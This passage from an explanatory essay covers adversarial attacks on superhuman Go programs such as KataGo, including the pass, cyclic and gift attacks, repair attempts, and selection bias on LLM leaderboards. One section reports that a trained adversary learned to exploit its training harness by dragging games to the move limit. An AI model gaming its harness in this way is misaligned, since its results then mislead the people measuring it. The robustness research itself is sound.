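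The third failure was a switch to a weaker network. Braun started with a small, fast network and trained a larger one on the same games, planning to switch to it later. At first, the program used training loss to decide when the larger network was ready. That network had a lower loss because it had gone through extra rounds of training on the stored games, but it was about 270 Elo weaker than the network it replaced. Its expected score against the old network was only 17%. Comparing its copy with the original didn't reveal the problem, because the copy was accurate and the network itself was weak.

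The larger network now has to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches against the current one. That score corresponds to a loss of 14 Elo, so the rule lets a slightly weaker network through, but it would almost certainly have stopped this one. A self-play match is a good safeguard against a large drop in strength, because the old network can easily exploit such a drop.

In Braun's attempt to save search time, a convenient measure again did not reflect playing strength. A learned controller gave more search to difficult positions and less to easy ones. With about the same total computation, its move choices agreed better with those of a much deeper search. But the networks trained on its games were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker against Stockfish than comparable networks trained with ordinary search. Braun suggests this happened because a shallow search can agree with a deep one in an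 easy position without teaching the network anything new.

### The case for self-play

Distrust of self-play long predates AlphaZero. Buchner (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, revisits a 2008 paper on the chess engine FUSc#. That paper cited experiments in which programs that learned by playing themselves had not produced satisfying results, which Buchner describes as the common view at the time. FUSc# learned evaluation weights from its games. It improved considerably after only 119 games, but its rating peaked at about 2000.

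Less than ten years later, AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone and beat Stockfish. It trained on about 44 million games, nearly 900 times the minimum of 50,000 that the 2008 paper estimated for FUSc#. It also had a neural network that learned its own features, and its search improved the training targets. The earlier programs may have failed because they lacked these things, not because self-play is a bad way to learn.

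AlphaZero beat Stockfish convincingly under a wide range of conditions, though it had never met Stockfish in training. It should have done badly if self-play had mostly taught it to exploit itself. Even if its self-play ratings were inflated, much of its improvement carried over to an unrelated opponent.

AlphaGo's development also suggests that self-play can lead to sound design decisions. Early versions judged positions by combining a value network with fast random games. As the value network improved, the tuner gave it increasing weight, and the team eventually dropped the random games. AlphaGo Zero, which didn't use them, beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 and Master 89–11. Both matches were between AlphaGo versions, so the margins may be inflated, but AlphaZero took the same approach and beat Stockfish.

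Matches like these are good evidence of general strength, but they test for blind spots only by accident. Stockfish and the professional players were playing to win with good moves, and a strong player has little reason to choose odd-looking moves just because AlphaZero or AlphaGo might misjudge them.

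## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers can look for an engine's blind spots by training a program solely to beat that engine. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo far stronger than any professional, yet human beginners can beat their program.

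### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly a player does against its worst possible opponent. If v(A, B) is A's expected score against B, averaged over both colours, then

exploitability(A) = ½ − (the lowest v(A, B) for any opponent B)

The ½ is the score a perfect player could guarantee. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always picks rock has an exploitability of ½, because paper beats rock every time, and a player who picks at random has an exploitability of 0. Game theorists call the opponent that holds A to its lowest score A's best response.

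Nobody can compute a best response in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) approximates one by keeping an engine fixed and training a second program to beat it. The second program trains by AlphaZero's method, except that its search uses the fixed engine's own network to predict that engine's moves. How well the second program does against the engine gives a lower bound on the engine's exploitability, since a true best response would do at least as well. In two small games where exploitability can be computed exactly, neural networks trained this way found 86 to 97% of it.

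A lower bound is of little use when training fails. In chess, the method beat an early version of the target engine but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspected that the program trained against them never won a game it could learn from, so the later versions may still have had weaknesses.

Exploitability is also a crude measure for chess and Go. An engine that always loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as an engine that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit.

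Their method worked much better in Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the final version of that study reports wins in 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and in 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. It is unclear whether that AlphaZero was superhuman, since Wang and colleagues estimate its strength as somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above that of the best human.

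### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a copy of the victim, KataGo, and that the victim doesn't change. The attacker can show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but can't see its weights. During games, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. People who wrote opening books in the 1990s had similar access to rival programs.

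Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. They didn't want to count a win by a better Go player as an attack.

The adversary's search resembles KataGo's own, except in how it picks KataGo's moves. It explores the adversary's moves with the usual PUCT formula, but draws KataGo's moves at random from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. Suppose a trap works unless the opponent finds one particular reply. A normal search that finds the reply will reject the trap. If KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of only 1%, the adversary's search will treat the trap as successful 99% of the time.

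This prediction works well when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's search at each KataGo turn inside the adversary's search, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues trained it against a series of increasingly strong victims. This curriculum had 28 stages for their main attack and began with an early KataGo network playing without search. Once the adversary won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later network. After it reached the strongest network, Wang and colleagues raised the threshold to 75% and increased KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move.

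Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, just under 14% of the estimated minimum of 15,881 days for KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

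### The pass attack

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point those stones surround. In these matches, White also got 6.5 points to compensate for moving second.

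Human players usually end a game before they have captured everything they could. They agree on which remaining stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them, and remove those stones before counting. Computer matches need an automatic rule. The Tromp-Taylor rules treat all stones still on the board as alive, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. KataGo's version first removes stones from areas that the opponent could hold even by passing on every turn.

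The first successful adversary exploited this rule. It secured one corner and scattered a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could easily have captured these stones, but it passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary got points for its corner, while most of KataGo's area counted for neither player because the weak stones were still on the board.

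This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. In 247 of 250 games examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost. After its final move, KataGo predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

Many Go players objected. In the forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several argued that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use, and that the researchers had scored them by rules it wasn't built for. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and receives the current rules as part of its input. When KataGo searches more, it also finds that passing would lose and plays on. One critic had attributed the result to a small difference between the training and test rules, but withdrew the objection after finding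 that the difference didn't matter in the example games.

A stronger objection was that the attack needed a KataGo with almost no search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the study, reported winning over 80% of games against a KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. According to the forum discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, couldn't get KataGo to pass in the published positions when it used even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues later retested the attack with settings closer to those of real matches. The adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits but 8% when it used 16, even though the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's full search.

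The pass attack revealed a real error in KataGo's network, but the error rarely mattered in practice. The attack depended on the test harness's automatic scoring and very low search limit. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in AlphaZero, which also passed in positions it wrongly evaluated as won. They noted that people would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

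### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no useful moves left outside completely safe territory. The patched KataGo won about 46% of its games against the original, so it was nearly as strong, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. The patch also created a new weakness, which another adversary learned to exploit. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so both players should pass, but the patched KataGo had to move.

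Training the main adversary against the patched KataGo produced a different attack, which also works against the original. The attack exploits KataGo's errors in evaluating whether a group of stones is safe. A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. To survive, a group without two eyes may have to escape, connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it.

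In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, presents one such game with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White with 600. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. From move 20, the adversary built a small group in the top left that most players would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

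At move 74 the adversary, playing White, began to use the apparently dead stones to surround a ring of Black's stones in the top left. Until move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

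KataGo's estimated chance of winning in these games often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture. In another game on the website, where KataGo used 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. It fell and rose once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

### The effect of more search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

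| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

If the adversary played both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate means KataGo with 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. The last two percentages have margins of error of 11 to 12 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear.

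KataGo lost most of its games to an adversary even when it searched 10 million positions per move, about 17,000 times as many as its opponent. A search that large takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, so a single game could take almost a week. The adversary did best when it searched 128 to 600 positions per move, and searching more didn't help it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more search helped KataGo in individual positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. However, these games came from an earlier adversary trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against much deeper search, and its traps took longer to play out. In five positions from games this adversary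 won against KataGo playing with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The sample is small and comes only from games KataGo lost, but it shows that no practical amount of search would avoid some of the traps.

### Other programs and wins by hand

The adversary also played two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo, so the predictions were often wrong.

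The adversary can't reliably beat the other programs at these low rates, but it still wins far more often than such a weak player should. In a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank in the top 250. The adversary's wins against both programs also came from the cyclic attack. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly.

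Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On KGS, an online Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. Pelrine also won when the program started with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones. A professional given nine handicap stones would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when the programs used 100,000 visits per move.

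The blog post turns the method into a recipe:

1. Make a small group that barely survives inside the program's territory.
2. While the program surrounds the group, loosely surround the program's stones from the outside.
3. Start filling the liberties of the ring, even if the fight looks lost.
4. Secure enough points elsewhere that capturing the ring wins the game, then finish the capture.

The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending. Other players have used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Unlike the winning lines in M-Chess's opening book, the attack doesn't rely on an exact sequence of moves, and it works against programs that the adversary never trained on.

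### A beginner that beats KataGo

The adversary plays Go badly. A member of the team who was new to the game beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues then let the public play it on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

The adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves in these games, so it might have done slightly better with a model of human play, though Wang and colleagues doubted that this would have made much difference. The adversary's losses to KataGo also suggest that it lacks basic skill. In four of the ten losses that Pelrine examined, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let the ring escape.

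These results are non-transitive. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even beginners beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't describe such results. GNU Go, the old program that many Go developers tested against, has a KGS rank of 10 to 11 kyu, which is above the adversary's level. Wang and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol is 2,068 Elo stronger than GNU Go, so by the Elo formula GNU Go should win about one game in 148,000 against him. The adversary should win even less often, but it won 97.3% of its games against a version of KataGo that is probably much stronger than Lee Sedol.

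The spinning-top theory predicts few cycles among strong players. The result is compatible with that theory because the adversary is a weak player. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned of such cases.

### Why the programs misjudge rings

In a comment on the blog post, Wu proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network needs many layers to count the liberties of a large group. For example, if a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and has one more of its own, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. This works for a chain of stones with two ends and for a chain that branches.

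In a ring, the message can return to its starting point, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties would appear to have fifteen after three laps. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so the simpler method would almost always work in training.

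Wu was more than 70% confident that the miscounting theory was roughly right. The best evidence is that KataGo usually judged a position correctly after Wu edited it to break the ring but keep the inner group surrounded. The blog post had questioned whether miscounting fully explained the failures, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that KataGo's success on those problems supports the theory, since it fails specifically when there is a large ring.

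Wang and colleagues compared how the network processed pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. In the 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. These differences disappeared when neither position had a complete ring. The same channels differed between the original network and one trained on positions with rings.

These tests make it very likely that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu suggests. The unusual channels may reflect the error without causing it. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm, so Wu's theory holds only if the network also relies on its own estimates, at least for groups that aren't yet close to capture.

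Others blamed self-play. In the forum discussion about the pass attack, a poster quoted a specialist in multi-agent systems who said textbooks already covered how simple self-play can fail to produce unexploitable players. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail. The textbook result implies that such weaknesses can exist, but it doesn't establish how hard they are to find in a very strong program.

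The two explanations are compatible. Rings may be hard for the network to learn, and self-play rarely produces the games that would correct the error. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo make similar mistakes, but this doesn't show which cause matters more, because all three used the same general kind of network as KataGo and followed AlphaZero's training method.

### Adding one or two stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors by editing positions instead of playing games. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that shouldn't matter, such as one deep inside territory that one side already controls. They then checked whether the program switched from a good move to a losing one.

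KataGo with 800 visits was the judge. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the judge's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. The edit succeeded if the program's new move lowered that chance by at least 50 points while its original move would still have been good. Lan and colleagues had the judge examine the original move in the edited position to reduce the risk that it would make the same mistake as the program.

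With two added stones, they found such an error in 92% of games when KataGo's network played without search. When KataGo searched with 50 visits, they found one in 13 of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones when it could have captured a much larger group.

These figures make the errors seem more common than they are, because a game counted as a success if just one of about 600,000 edited positions worked. But many of the errors were obvious to people. Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm all the mistakes made without search, but only 70% of those made with it.

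Lan and colleagues found that the programs rely too heavily on the most recent move. They had the network evaluate each position twice, changing the order of recent moves the second time, and averaged the two results. This reduced the success rate of attacks that add a single stone against KataGo's network from 84% to 58% on the AlphaGo Zero games.

Wang and colleagues objected that the edited positions are unrealistic, because their move history implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have much easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't steer a program into these positions during a game. They criticised the pass attack because KataGo would win those games under realistic scoring. The cyclic attack avoids both problems, since the adversary reaches its positions through legal moves and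 captures KataGo's stones on the board.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because they estimate its rating at about 4500 when it uses 512 visits per move, more than 600 points above the top human player. They reached this figure by chaining comparisons between programs, starting with ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four leading professionals. Each step relies on strength being transitive, and the cyclic attack shows that it isn't always. But the margin is so large that KataGo would almost certainly beat any professional who didn't know about its weakness.

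The blog post argues that the word "superhuman" no longer fits if a strong amateur can repeatedly beat the best programs. One commenter objected that the credit belongs mostly to the adversary, which needed a lot of computation to find the attack. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that someone who beat Magnus Carlsen using a flaw a computer had found in one of his favourite openings would still have won the game.

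The commenter answered that training against a perfect simulation of Carlsen for millions of games would go well beyond normal preparation. The author thought the simplicity of the attack mattered more. Pelrine couldn't memorise millions of positions and had to learn a general strategy and work out how to apply it in each game. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any weakness that a generally poor player could exploit so consistently.

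The dispute resembles the one over M-Chess's opening book, where the winner had also studied an opponent that couldn't adapt. Later training on examples of the attack helped KataGo only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes new cyclic attacks that still beat retrained versions.

Both sides can be right because they use "superhuman" differently. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people when they play normal Go, but not in the sense that no person can beat it consistently. A high rating supports only the first claim, because it comes from games against opponents who weren't trying to exploit that program. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had used KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting this weakness.

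## Attempts to repair the Go programs

David Wu began training KataGo on cyclic positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests this repair and two others: training an attacker and a defender against each other in repeated rounds, and building the program around a different type of network. All three repaired programs won nearly all their games against the original adversary but lost most of those against new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained to beat them.

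The new adversaries used the same training method as the original and searched 600 positions per move. Most of them started from an existing adversary, which reduced the compute needed for training. Training compute is given below in GPU-days, or days on one V100 graphics processor. The compute used to train a program is a useful baseline, because a copy of the program scores 50% against it. If an attacker can reach 50% with a small fraction of that compute, the program isn't robust.

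### Training from cyclic positions

KataGo starts some of its self-play training games from hand-picked positions instead of an empty board. Wu added positions based on the original adversary's attack, and at first 0.08% of self-play games began from them. Go players online found more examples, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. In these games KataGo plays both sides of a fight over a ring of stones, and the results correct the network's evaluation of such positions.

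The repair worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against an unrepaired KataGo playing without search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, also playing without search, beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). But when Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

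By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days against new KataGo networks as they came out. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied its shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had blocked many versions of the attack and left only a narrow one.

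Wu added positions from the new attack in February 2024. By May 2024, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network, using 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. The retrained adversary builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

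The adversary with the larger ring also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. KataGo therefore already had this weakness before the February repair, but the earlier adversary had not found it. The earlier figures don't show that KataGo had become easier to beat since December.

### An attack without a ring

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. To look for different attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of its games against the network when KataGo used 512 visits per move. They estimate that 64 visits are enough for the network to exceed the highest human rating on record.

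In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly places two stones where the adversary can capture them. In one game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it gave away two stones, and the adversary took them. KataGo would normally have taken one stone back, but this would have repeated an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary used the free move to save a group that should have died. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

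KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids. The gift would have gained nothing even without the rule. The attack became much less effective above about 1,000 visits, because the damage comes within a few moves of the gift and a slightly deeper search finds it. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come long before the capture. After Wu added gift positions in February 2024, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

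The gift adversary also began to overfit to the harness during training. Training games on a full-size board stopped after 900 moves, and the software scored the position as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures back and forth, and 59% of games reached the limit. This could have let it win games that it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced their share to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than any ordinary loss, which reduced it to zero.

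### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the search for new ones. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo as the defender and the original adversary as its opponent. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against that defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength in normal play.

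After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. At 256 visits, each defender had quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play poor Go.

The ninth-round adversary, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still used a ring, now around a small, diamond-shaped group. Most of the earlier adversaries had differed from one another in similar ways, such as the size of the inner group or the ring's distance from the centre. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

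An undertrained attacker can make a defence look better than it is. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their defenders at 16 visits or more, so the defenders might have seemed secure if the experiment had ended there. The ninth adversary, however, beat all nine defenders, even at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders. One won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. It is called the atari attack, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the adversary first gets the defender to form bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally very hard to cut, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the player can connect through the remaining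 space. In this attack, the joints become part of a ring of stones. When the adversary threatens to cut one, the defender connects it, and the connecting stone fills the ring's second-to-last liberty. The adversary then captures the whole ring. The defender could have saved it by capturing any of several loose stones.

The other adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It began each game by passing several times. When the adversary played Black, the defender could have passed too and won immediately on the points White gets for moving second, but a KataGo setting prevented this. With the setting off, the attack no longer worked for Black, though Tseng and colleagues think training without the setting would probably have produced some other cyclic attack.

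### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

All the programs known to lose to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks, which mostly pass information between neighbouring points. Wu theorizes that this design causes KataGo to miscount a ring's liberties. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the error.

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, and trained it from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, it reached an estimated rating of 3863, just below the highest human rating of 3877. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger sequence, which early versions of KataGo also had trouble with.

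The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This was a lot of compute compared with the transformer's own training, but only because the transformer had trained so briefly. The same adversary also beat a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained as a comparison, so the weakness it exploited wasn't specific to transformers.

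In a position that was winning for Black on a small 11×11 board, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% with 512 visits. The estimate fell to 1.7% when Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, which suggests that the ring caused the error. Because a transformer makes this error too, convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, but they can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

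Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a mixed network on a million games by strong human players. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the original attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. This is good evidence that the mixed network handles known rings better than a convolutional one. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against it, and the original adversary had also done badly against KataGo's May 2023 network.

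### Overfitting to the known attacks

When a developer adds each new attack to the training data, the list of known attacks becomes part of the test harness. The program can get better at resisting the listed attacks without improving as much against attacks in general. For example, KataGo's May 2024 network, playing with 4,096 visits, lost 3% of its games to the adversary whose positions Wu had added and 75% to the adversary with the larger ring. More games against the old adversary would not have exposed this weakness, just as more positions of the same kind couldn't correct the edge knights in Slow Chess.

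In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), Wu explains why the list is so hard to complete. Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false and won't keep the group alive. In a ring, eyes that look false by this rule can be real. People tend to understand the exception once someone explains it, but the network seems to learn it only from many examples. A fight over a ring can also involve different numbers of liberties, eyes of different sizes, repeated captures, and three or four groups at once. Training can cover most of these combinations and still miss some that an adversary will find.

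Wu corrected a narrower problem, KataGo's mistakes in the flying dagger opening, by adding positions from that sequence. The method may have worked better there because the opening always starts from the same corner pattern, whereas a ring can form almost anywhere and in many shapes.

There is also some evidence that training against a broader list of attacks protects against attacks outside it. The adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the defender trained over nine rounds, which had never trained against that adversary. The ninth-round adversary won 66% of games against the December network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first adversary relied on an unusually narrow attack.

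### Costlier attacks and more useful search

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The table shows the new adversaries' win rates at different numbers of defender visits per move. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the defender.

| Defender | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
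|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | narrow ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine-round defender | early passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | retrained original | – | – | 78% | 467% |

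Before the repairs, the original adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used ten million. Against the repaired networks, the win rates were lower and fell faster as KataGo searched more. Search still helped less than it should have, since Tseng and colleagues found that each defender needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a fixed copy of itself.

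Attacks became harder to train mainly against deep search. The atari adversary needed about 500 GPU-days of training to win more than 60% of games against the nine-round defender at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed against the unrepaired KataGo. Training it to beat the defender at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as long, and it made little progress beyond that.

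Tseng and colleagues estimate that the nine-round defender was also 107 Elo weaker than the 2022 KataGo at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman. They had simplified KataGo's training in several ways, so the games against adversaries may not account for the whole difference.

Training a Go program to resist known attacks took much less compute than finding the attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if someone finds a faster way to produce them. Until then, the defender has to find attacks as well as train against them, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

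The results for human players were also mixed. Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the narrow-ring attack at 512 visits. With the large-ring attack, Pelrine beat KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

Even an ordinary amateur can defend against these attacks. In a cyclic attack, the defender can usually survive by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. By this standard, none of the repaired programs was as robust as a person.

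### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the most recent version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked. They left out a larger and stronger network from the same month because it would have required changes to their software.

In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable in all such positions.

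KataGo has since changed to transformer networks. According to its update log, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. By November, the highest-rated network was a transformer.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on these new networks, so it is unclear how robust they are. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone fixed the problem. But their transformer was weaker and had never trained on Wu's cyclic positions, so the results may not apply to KataGo's. The new networks' high ratings don't show that they are robust, because the ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks.

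## Evidence of the same failures in benchmarks for frontier models

Developers of large language models also improve them by repeated testing. They train several versions, run them on benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and release one that does well. Frontier models (the most capable ones) can also work as agents, which use tools and take many steps without help. An agent's test harness includes the prompts, the tools, the model's memory between steps, and the person or program that grades the result.

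### Picking the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a statistical model closely related to Elo.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on about two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many versions in private and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March, while academic labs had none.

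Publishing only the best of many scores causes the same selection bias as keeping the patches that did best in a test. Singh and colleagues simulated this bias, but their paper gives two incompatible results. In one place, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to what luck alone would produce. Without ties, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 347.4/√3000, or about 6.3 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. If a third of the votes were ties, the figure would fall to between 11 and 12.

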